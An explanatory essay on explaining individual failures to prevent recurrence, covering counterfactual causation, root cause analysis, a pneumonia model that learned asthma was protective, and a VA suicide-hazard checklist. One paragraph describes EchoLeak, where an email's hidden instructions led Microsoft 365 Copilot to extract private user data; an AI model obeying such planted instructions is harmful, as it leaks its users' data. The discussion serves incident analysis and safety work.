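# Why explaining individual AI failures matters for preventing future ones

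## What it means to explain one failure, and how to tell whether that prevents the next

Failure analysis is the study of why a system failed on a particular occasion, usually to prevent the same failure from happening again. Aviation and nuclear power have long practised it, hospitals borrowed it from them, and companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) are beginning to adopt it. It differs from measuring accuracy, which is the share of cases a system gets right. A common view in AI is that making a model easier to explain makes it less accurate, since the models that perform best tend to be the hardest to understand. The opposite view is that explaining single failures makes later versions of a system more accurate, because each explanation shows what to change.

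In an invented example, an online shop handles refunds with an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. This agent's tools are a search of the order database and a link to the payment system. A customer asks for a refund on a £30 kettle. The agent searches her orders, and the search tool returns the ten most recent, with no sign that there are more. The kettle is the eleventh. The agent refunds the closest match on the list, a £300 coffee machine, and sends the customer a confirmation.

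When the agent gets a refund wrong, people tend to ask together how often this happens, why it happened this time, and who is to blame, but each question needs its own evidence. Finding the error rate requires counting wrong refunds, and a count of, say, twenty in 20,000 would be the same whatever had caused them. Explaining this error requires examining this particular refund. Assigning blame requires rules about who owed what to whom, and the shop may have to bear the loss even if nobody there could have known about the ten-order limit.

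Correctly explaining a failure may barely change the agent's overall accuracy, even if the fix matters a good deal to the people it spares. If the agent handles 98% of requests correctly and the ten-order limit causes one request in a thousand to fail, lifting the limit raises accuracy only to 98.1%.

The wrong refund is an incident, an event in which a system's use or malfunction caused harm. If a clerk had stopped the payment in time, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act cover harm that has happened, while that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm.

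### An explanation as a counterfactual claim

Explaining a failure means identifying the conditions that produced it, such that changing them would have prevented it. In the refund case, the explanation might be that the agent would have refunded the kettle if the search tool had returned all eleven orders. Philosophers call this kind of statement a counterfactual because it supposes something that did not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the best-known theory of causation based on counterfactuals, which David Lewis published in 1973. In Lewis's theory, if *c* and *e* are two distinct events that both occurred, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. To imagine that change, one holds the past fixed up to about the moment of *c*, removes *c*, and lets events continue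 from there. Engineers can sometimes actually do this with an AI agent by rerunning it from a recorded point with one thing changed.

Accident investigators use the same test and call it "but-for". In *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*, Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022) find it in US air accident reports, such as the one on Asiana Flight 214, which implied that the accident would not have happened but for a lack of pilot training. They write that safety engineers rely on the test because, where one accident can kill many people, nobody can wait for enough accidents to do statistics.

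Explaining how a model works in general is different from explaining one failure. "Agents make more mistakes when their instructions are long" is a claim about kinds of events. *From Type to Token* (2026) distinguishes such claims from claims about single events by how one would check them. Regularities across a population support a general claim, while a claim about a single event depends on what would have happened to that event under other conditions. One can be true without the other. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that a cause can be genuine in general and still make no difference in a particular case. The refund agent's instructions may have been long, and long instructions may well do harm on average, but shortening them would not have put the kettle on the list.

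Chance complicates the test because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. One successful rerun therefore proves very little. Lewis allowed for chance with a looser definition: *e* depends on *c* if *e* would have been much less likely without *c*. Suppose engineers run the refund request a hundred times with the short list and get sixty wrong refunds, then a hundred times with the full list and get two. The short list caused the failure, even though the full list would not have guaranteed a correct refund.

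Backup causes are a harder problem. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The first shot caused the death, but without it the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis dealt with such cases by tracing a chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. Even so, disarming only the first assassin would not have prevented the death. Suppose the shop's product table also lists the kettle under the coffee machine's code. The ten-order limit did lead to the wrong refund, but if an engineer lifts only the limit, the same refund will go wrong again. That is why the definition above uses the plural "conditions" and includes the test of whether changing them would have prevented the failure.

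Even without a backup, several counterfactuals are usually true together. The refund would have gone right if the list had been complete, if the agent's instructions had let it ask the customer a question, or if the payment system had compared the product with the request. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues report two standing criticisms of but-for reasoning, which are that it can lead investigators to reduce many interacting conditions to a single chain and to stop once they have found somebody who departed from procedure. They propose using a probabilistic model of the whole system to estimate how likely the accident would have been under the counterfactual. An investigator can then compare candidate causes, though the estimates can be no better than the model.

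### From a failure to its prevention

To prevent a failure from recurring, someone has to notice it, record what happened, reconstruct the sequence of events, explain why it happened, choose a corrective action (a change based on the analysis), check that the action works, and apply it wherever else the same thing could go wrong. If any of these steps fails, people may never reach a correct explanation, or the one they reach may be useless.

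Failures can go unnoticed. The shop learns of the £300 refund if someone complains, but a customer who is £270 better off may not complain. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Other industries value near misses because there are so many of them. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a US guide to hospital investigations, puts near misses at 10 to 300 times the number of harmful events they precede.

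Recording and reconstruction depend on the log, the record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings during a run. If an agent mistakes a kettle for a coffee machine and the log leaves out what the search tool returned, an engineer can see the mistake but not whether the search result led to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need, including the exact version of the model, its random seed, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Public incident databases, which rely on news articles and voluntary reports, contain almost none of this information.

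One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an email with hidden instructions extract a user's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but it isn't clear from the public notices whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. A fix for one fault might not fix the other, and outsiders can't tell which one Microsoft fixed.

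Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design, such as an instruction never to ask the customer questions. Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as a search tool that cuts its list short. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs, such as failing to notice that the list had no kettle; the term does not imply a humanlike mind. An agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action (also called its chain of thought), can help find such errors. But the trace does not always reflect what caused the output, so a reason found there is a hypothesis that needs the counterfactual test like any other.

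The later steps fail for more ordinary reasons. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, cite estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of the actions their investigations recommend. They add that action plans tend to stay inside the organisation that wrote them, so other hospitals may not learn of a problem until they have the same accident.

### Root cause analysis and the action hierarchy

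Hospitals usually work through these steps with root cause analysis (RCA), a structured inquiry into what contributed to an incident and what should change. Engineers first developed it for industrial accidents. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from a US government health agency, separates active errors, which people make at the point of contact with a complex system, from latent errors, the hidden weaknesses that let those mistakes through. In its best-known example, a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The analysis found 17 distinct errors, among them a home-made scheduling system that identified patients by name and not by record number. A less thorough inquiry could easily have blamed only the nurse who sent the patient for the procedure without a consent form.

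The National Patient Safety Foundation's version of the procedure begins within 72 hours. A team of four to six people who took no part in the event interviews those who did, visits the site, and draws a diagram comparing what happened with what should have happened. The team then lists the contributing factors, with evidence for each, and proposes actions. The inquiry should take no more than 30 to 45 days. One named person, not a committee, is responsible for each action. Each action also has a measure, either of process (whether staff carried it out) or of outcome (whether it did any good).

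The foundation does not accept "human error" as a root cause, because if a well-trained person made a mistake in ordinary conditions, another will make it too. It sends crimes, abuse of patients and deliberately unsafe acts to a separate process. It also bars the use of findings to punish staff, partly because people who fear the result stop reporting. Peerally and colleagues think healthcare has muddled this point. Staff know that disciplinary hearings and courts carry on whatever an investigator promises, so clearly assigning learning and judging to different people would work better than a slogan about no blame.

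Once a team has its list of conditions, it has to decide which to change, and the counterfactual test does not settle that. The action hierarchy ranks corrective actions from strong (remove the hazard by design) to weak (train or remind people). The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it in 2001 from a scheme that other industries had used for decades to protect workers. Fitting medical tubes with connectors that cannot join the wrong device is a strong action. Using a checklist before the first incision is intermediate, since it helps memory but somebody still has to use it. Training staff to handle awkward equipment is weak. In the refund case, a payment tool that rejects any refund for the wrong product would presumably rank as strong, and adding an instruction for the agent to take care would rank as weak.

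Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital that explained an error soundly but responded with weak measures. A surgeon at this large hospital implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, ran a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, a different surgeon there implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had picked it.

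Such choices are typical, at least in Hong Kong. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, graded the 760 recommendations in 214 investigation reports from the territory's public hospitals. They rated 18 as strong (2%), 116 as medium (15%) and 626 as weak (82%). Training and education accounted for 466 of the 760. Hospitals were therefore mostly choosing actions that rank low in the hierarchy, but Kwok and colleagues did not measure what happened afterwards, so we can't tell from their study whether those actions failed. The hierarchy rests on sound engineering sense, but a "strong" rating is still a prediction, and Peerally and colleagues listed the hierarchy among the ideas that healthcare had yet to evaluate.

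### Why prevention is hard to measure

Suppose the shop used to see four wrong refunds of this kind a year, lifts the ten-order limit, and sees none the next year. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ), where λ is the number expected that year. For four expected failures, that chance is e^(−4), or about 2%, so something has probably changed. If the shop used to see only one a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1), or about 37%, even if lifting the limit did nothing. It would take three years in a row without a failure to bring the chance of such a run by luck down to about 5%.

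A related rule applies when one can count the attempts. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate after *n* trials with no failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications to use this rule, which they credit to the statistician Hanley. The approximation is good for *n* above 30. After 300 clean refunds, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%, which is ten times the one in a thousand it started with. Had it changed nothing, it would still have had a 74% chance of 300 clean refunds. It would need 3,000 clean refunds to bring the bound down to the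 old rate and 30,000 to demonstrate a tenfold improvement.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but a faulty update that hits every customer at once would violate that assumption. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether to count repeats of one failure, or harms from one model across many deployments, as one incident or many.

Often nobody knows *n*, the number of times a failure could have happened. Measuring recurrence requires both *n* and a count of later failures of the same kind, and incident reports supply only the count. Hong Kong's public hospitals reported 445 events of the most serious class between October 2007 and September 2019. Without the number of operations and admissions, that total cannot show whether care became safer. Whether two failures are of the same kind also depends on how they are described. The two cataract patients suffered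 the same failure if it is described as "wrong lens", but different ones if it is "assistant brings in a second lens".

The number of recorded incidents may also rise as a hospital gets safer, because staff report more when they see that reports lead to changes, according to the National Patient Safety Foundation. Punishing staff may lower the number without making the hospital safer.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, can also make a useless fix look effective. If a hundred shops each average one wrong refund a year, about eight of them will have three or more in a given year by chance alone. Those eight are the most likely to call in an investigator. Even if the investigator's recommendation has no effect, they will average one failure the following year, and the investigation will seem to have cut failures by two-thirds or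 more.

A control group would guard against that mistake, but organisations rarely have one, since few would knowingly leave a hazard in place for comparison. They can instead compare organisations that investigate a lot with those that do not. PSNet cites a 2013 study of US veterans' hospitals in which those that carried out fewer than four root cause analyses had higher rates of adverse events than those that carried out more. This could be because investigation prevents harm, or because careful hospitals both investigate more and harm fewer patients. An AI agent's task, unlike surgery, can be repeated to test a change. With a complete log, engineers can run the same request 3,000 times with the change and 3,000 times without it, though only under the conditions they have thought to reproduce.

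## A pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

Testing a model on thousands of cases won't expose a fault if the cases all mask it in the same way. A US research project on pneumonia ran into this problem in the 1990s. Its models accurately predicted deaths among patients whose records weren't used in training, but some of the models had learned that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and presents a new model built from the same data.

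The project aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Home care is far cheaper, and for low-risk patients it is also safer. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them had died. Each record contained 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding. Another was a neural network with about 600 weights, and nobody could easily inspect it to see what it had learned.

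The researchers tested each model by having it pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counting how many of them had died. Among the 10% a model ranked safest, about 435 people, typically no more than two had died, and among the safest 30%, fewer than 1.5% had. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so reliably distinguishing logistic regression from any of the others would have required at least 27,000 patients, and in one comparison 2.6 million.

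Other neural networks from the project did better. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who lived (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). The best networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, and scored 0.86 to its 0.77 on the project's other dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes the second dataset, which covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, and compares eleven models on it. A neural network again performed best.

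### Where the asthma rule came from

One of the project's methods produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. On one dataset, it produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Any doctor would find this odd, because asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for a patient who stays at home.

The rule nevertheless described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 findings recorded that treatment, so the models could learn that asthma patients survived more often but not that intensive care was the reason.

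Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital records predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients. The prediction counts as accurate because 5% of them died in the test set. A doctor who trusts it sends such patients home, and 25% of them die. Testing on ten times as many patients from the same hospitals would only confirm the 5% figure more precisely.

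Cooper and colleagues had stated in 1997 that this relied on the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They needed the assumption because their records covered only people in hospital. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested it, but they ruled that out as unethical because some very sick people would have been sent home. They suggested instead giving the tool to a random half of doctors and comparing how their patients fared with how the other doctors' patients did.

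The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based method had. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs. But according to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or above.

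### A readable model with the same accuracy

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that people could correct as easily as logistic regression but that was as accurate as the opaque ones. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. For a patient with findings x₁, x₂ and so on, it calculates the probability of death *p* from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

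Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that gives the risk score for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of findings. Logistic regression is the special case in which there are no pair terms and every curve is a straight line. Because the scores add up, a doctor can look at the curves one at a time. A patient at the baseline risk of about 10% has a total score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises this patient's risk to about 23%.

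The table gives the AUC of this model and four others on two tasks. For the second task, the models trained on nearly 200,000 patients and then predicted which of about 100,000 others would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
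| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models and are hard to read. The GA2M beat both on pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The table has no neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the 1990s networks at roughly 0.86, about level with the GA2M. Using a readable model therefore sacrificed almost no accuracy on these data.

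The GA2M also learned the asthma pattern, which appeared as a negative score on a graph, where an expert could set the score to zero or redraw the graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, and would remove those scores if further investigation confirmed it. The 1990s team missed both of these patterns even though it had worked with readable models. A readable model lets people find such faults, but someone has to suspect them and check.

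The graph showed what the model had learned about asthma, but explaining why it had learned this required knowing how hospitals treated asthma patients. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal, since adding or removing one finding can change the curves for others.

The case is weaker evidence for prevention than its fame suggests. The researchers caught the rule before any doctor relied on it, so there were no deaths to compare before and after the repair, and Caruana and colleagues report no trial of a repaired model on patients. Correcting the asthma score would probably lower the model's AUC on the old test set, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often, so anyone who judged the repair by AUC would probably undo it.

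### The argument for choosing the more accurate model

A common view is that readable models are less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes, as an example, a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which described an "inherent tension" between readability and accuracy. If that is right, a hospital that insists on explanations is accepting more mistakes. For example, if an opaque system gets 8% of diagnoses wrong and a readable one gets 10% wrong, the readable system misdiagnoses twenty more patients in every thousand.

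The philosopher Alex John London made the argument most sharply in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. He argued that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the errors. That exception leaves room for a less accurate model that can be shown to do more good.

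Others have added that human reasoning is opaque too. Doctors act on colleagues' judgements without being able to observe the thinking behind them, and people often invent reasons for their own decisions afterwards. The public seems to share London's priorities. In a study of citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less inclined to favour explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

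The pneumonia project also provides some support for this side. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2005 that for a common and costly disease, even small improvements in prediction were likely to improve care significantly, so it was important to seek the best-performing model. At 4.1 million US cases a year, the estimate they cited, one percentage point is 41,000 patients.

One way to avoid the choice is to keep the opaque model and attach a second program that explains its outputs. Hatherley and colleagues doubt that this works, because such explanations only approximate what the model computed, and users must then ask whether the explanation is faithful. Their sources for this worry include *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 *Science* article by Boris Babic and colleagues. They add that a scan with the influential areas highlighted gives a doctor who disagrees with the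 diagnosis little reason to change her mind.

### Two replies

Hatherley and colleagues accept that accuracy matters but deny that the more accurate model always helps patients more. A diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it properly, and doctors may ignore a tool they don't understand. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and where the system seems opaque. If a system is right 92% of the time but doctors overrule it half the time, its accuracy is a poor guide to what happens to patients. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a widespread preference for readable models would be a reason to build them even if the preference were a prejudice.

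That last argument depends on how doctors behave, which may differ between tools and change as doctors get used to AI. It is a good reason to measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy, but it can't show in advance which model will lead to better outcomes.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and denies that the trade-off exists in many important cases. In a 2019 article that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she argues that simple models can usually match complex ones when the data are well prepared and consist of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. Both results in the table above fit her claim. The claim is harder to support for images, where deep neural networks generally do best, although Rudin and a co-author point to several studies in which researchers made such networks easier to understand without losing much accuracy.

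Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy over time. She writes that the difference in performance between two algorithms is often small, and that people who understand their results can process the data better "at the next iteration", so "more interpretability leads to better overall accuracy, not worse". London compares two finished models that a hospital is choosing between, whereas Rudin considers later versions. Both could be right, depending on how much each revision improves the model.

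### What a repair does to the error rate

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. An investigation explains one cause, which accounts for a share *s* of those errors. A fix removes a share *r* of the errors with that cause but introduces new errors in a share *n* of all cases. Then

new error rate = *e*(1 − *s*·*r*) + *n*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *e* = 8%, *s* = 3/8, *r* = 4/5 and *n* = 0. In a thousand cases the system makes 80 errors, of which 30 have the explained cause. The fix removes 24 of those 30, so 56 errors remain and the error rate falls to 5.6%. The fix is worth making only if *n* is smaller than *e*·*s*·*r*, which is 2.4 percentage points in this example.

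A readable system that starts with a 10% error rate needs *s*·*r* = 0.2 to match an opaque one at 8% that nobody repairs. That may take several repairs. In the refund example, the ten-order limit caused only one error in twenty, so *s* was 1/20. Even with perfect fixes, engineers would have to fix four causes of that size to remove a fifth of the errors. If each round of analysis removes a tenth of the remaining errors, the readable system's error rate falls from 10% to 9%, then 8.1%, then about 7.3%, dropping below the opaque system's in the third round. This is probably optimistic, since engineers tend to find the most common causes first, so later rounds would remove fewer errors.

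The opaque system may also improve. If its engineers remove a share *y* of its errors, the readable system has to lose a share 0.2 + 0.8*y* of its own to match it. With *y* = 0.1, that is 28%, compared with 20% if the opaque system doesn't improve.

Engineers can often diagnose an opaque system from outside. To find out what a neural network had learned about asthma, the pneumonia team could have changed asthma from "yes" to "no" in a patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk rose. If it did, the network was treating asthma as protective. This is the counterfactual test applied to a model, and it doesn't require knowing the model's weights.

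Such a test finds only the faults that someone thinks to look for. Checking each of the 46 findings is easy, and checking all 1,035 pairs is manageable. But even if every finding were a yes or no, there would be 2⁴⁶ possible patients, or about 70 trillion, which is too many to check. The advantage of a readable model is therefore mainly in finding faults that nobody suspected. That advantage shrinks once someone has noticed a failure, because the investigator then has a particular case to start from.

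The formula also assumes that *e* counts errors under the conditions in which people will use the system. On the pneumonia test set, the asthma rule caused no apparent errors, so *s* was zero, and correcting the rule would have counted as an increase in errors, *n*. If doctors had used the model to send patients home, the same rule might have caused some of its worst mistakes.

### Explanations shown to users at the moment of decision

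Much of the research on explainable AI is about showing users a reason alongside each answer, in the hope that they will notice when the answer is wrong, rather than about repair. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The members of the public each looked at twelve photographs and decided whether a mark on the skin was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. An AI model also gave an answer for each photograph, and it was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the model's answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

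Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but the written explanations made people follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the answer alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with explanations and 14.6 without them. The extra harm from the explanations was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.035).

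People who saw written explanations still did slightly better overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the gains and losses stayed the same, written explanations would help more than the answer alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But they helped by making people agree more often with a mostly reliable model, so they could not also have helped people catch more of its mistakes.

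In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations more often applied medical criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see, and rarely invented features. Zewe adds in an MIT news report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

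The physicians had a harder task because they had to name the disease themselves. Without help, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points and a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. Wrong answers from the AI barely affected the physicians. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their expertise, and medical students doing the same task did defer to the AI more. But the contrast with the public may be partly because the physicians started at 11.5%, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found that wrong AI answers mislead experts too.

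The written explanations did help physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy than it had been without AI. Among physicians who saw these explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points when the AI's answer came before they had made up their own minds. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

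GPT-4V is an old model, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model might write more careful explanations, but the design of the experiment would still be a problem. One model made the diagnosis, and another was given that diagnosis and wrote a justification for it, which didn't have to match what had led the first model to its answer. Such an explanation doesn't identify what would have changed the outcome, so it doesn't explain the failure in a way that helps prevent the next one.

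The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a plausible explanation doesn't protect users from a wrong answer, at least when the users are not experts. They don't settle whether analysis after a failure works. Participants looking at a mole had to decide whether the AI was right, whereas an investigator already knows it was wrong, has days rather than seconds, and can change one condition and run the system again. Even so, engineers can also be misled by a fluent explanation if they don't test it. Evidence on whether analysis after a failure works has to come from before-and-after comparisons, or from experiments such as those in which an AI agent retries a task with a written diagnosis of its earlier attempt.

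## Suicides on US veterans' psychiatric wards: a case where analysis was followed by fewer deaths

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has more than 150 hospitals, requires a root cause analysis of every suicide by an inpatient. When its researchers read several years of these analyses together, they found that physical hazards on the psychiatric wards had played a part in most of the cases. In November 2007 the VA ordered its hospitals to look for such hazards and remove them. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) compares suicides on the wards before and after the order, over fifteen years in total. It reports 24 before the order and five in the eight years after it.

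### How single analyses became a checklist

The VA founded its National Center for Patient Safety at the end of the 1990s. The first root cause analysis (RCA) in the centre's database dates from January 1999, and in 2000 the RCA system replaced an older procedure called focused review, according to *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002). A patient safety manager at each hospital scores events by their actual and potential severity and frequency to decide which deserve most attention.

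At first, hospitals mostly responded with measures that rank low in the action hierarchy. *Actions and implementation strategies to reduce suicidal events* (2006) examined 43 analyses of single suicides and 94 group analyses covering 775 cases of non-fatal self-harm. For the non-fatal cases, the main causes were poor assessment and communication of risk, stress in patients' lives, and a need for training. Of the resulting action plans, 48% changed a policy, 30% trained staff and 14% changed clinical care. The researchers judged that 88% of the actions addressed the cause adequately, but hospitals had fully carried out only about two-thirds of those.

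A single hospital could hardly have discovered that a hazard in its building was part of a wider pattern, because deaths were so rare. The 24 deaths in seven years average one per facility every 33 years across the 113 facilities that later used the checklist. A team investigating one death would see a hazard among many other conditions and could not tell whether it mattered elsewhere. In *Inpatient suicide and suicide attempts in Veterans Affairs hospitals*, Mills, DeRosier and Ballot (2008) read seven years of reports from across the VA and looked for circumstances that had made suicide attempts easier.

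Pooling the reports wasn't enough by itself, since the 2006 study also pooled hundreds of cases and its findings were about communication and training. That study covered self-harm in general and sorted cases by root cause, whereas Mills and colleagues looked at how events unfolded inside hospitals. This difference in focus probably explains why the building stood out only in their study.

In 2006 a working group at the centre looked for national safety standards for psychiatric wards and found none, according to the trade publication U.S. Medicine. The psychologist Peter Mills then brought together doctors, nurses, engineers and others to write a checklist, using the database of RCA reports. The checklist was voluntary at first, but the VA soon made it compulsory. Every hospital with a ward for actively suicidal patients had to inspect it every three months, report the hazards it found and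 removed, and write a plan for anything that still did not meet the requirements. In 2010 the inspections were reduced to twice a year.

The 113 facilities identified 7,642 hazards, about 68 each, and had removed 5,834 of them (76.3%) by the end of the first year, according to *A checklist to identify inpatient suicide hazards in veterans affairs hospitals* (DeRosier, Miller and colleagues, 2010). About 2% of the hazards were critical and another 27% were serious.

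Inspecting whole rooms also helped with backup causes, since removing only the hazard involved in one death may leave others in the same room. A list drawn from many cases covers hazards that have not yet harmed anyone on that ward.

### Deaths before and after

The table gives the yearly rates that Watts and colleagues published. The last column is estimated from those rates and the average of about 78,000 admissions a year, and it adds up to their totals of 24 and five.

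| Year | Suicides per 100,000 admissions | Suicides per million days of care | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2002 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 2003 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 2004 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2005 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2006 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 2007 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2008 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
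| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average suicide rate fell 82%, from 4.2 per 100,000 admissions before the checklist to 0.74 after it. Luck alone is a poor explanation, because if 29 deaths were spread at random over fifteen years, the chance of five or fewer occurring in the last eight would be about 1 in 14,000.

Watts and colleagues used their main statistical test only to check whether the improvement had worn off. They took the rate for 2008 to 2010 as a reference and tested repeatedly whether the rate for 2011 to 2015 had risen above it. Repeated testing normally produces false alarms, so they used the Poisson maximized sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for repeated testing and which researchers also use to watch for rare side effects of vaccines. It compares how well a raised rate and the reference rate each explain the deaths so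 far, and gives a signal if the ratio passes a set threshold. Watts and colleagues also set a limit of two deaths, the lowest number in any year before the checklist. Only one patient died in those five years, so there was no signal. This is good evidence that the rate stayed low, but it doesn't show why the rate fell.

The size of the fall also depends on the baseline. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, which appears on the web page for the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, found 2.64 suicides per 100,000 admissions before the checklist and 0.87 after it, a drop of 67%. Watts and colleagues don't explain why the baseline in their later study is so much higher.

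### Whether the checklist caused the fall

The rate was already falling before the checklist became compulsory, from a peak of 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007. A decline of about 11% a year best fits the deaths from 2001 to 2007, and if it had continued, there would have been about twelve deaths from 2008 to 2015. There were five, so the checklist seems to have prevented some. But 24 deaths are too few to estimate the earlier trend precisely. A decline of 20% a year fits them nearly as well, and would have led to about five deaths in the later period even without the checklist.

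Part of that early decline might be due to analysis, because hospitals had already been acting on their own RCAs for years. Watts and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

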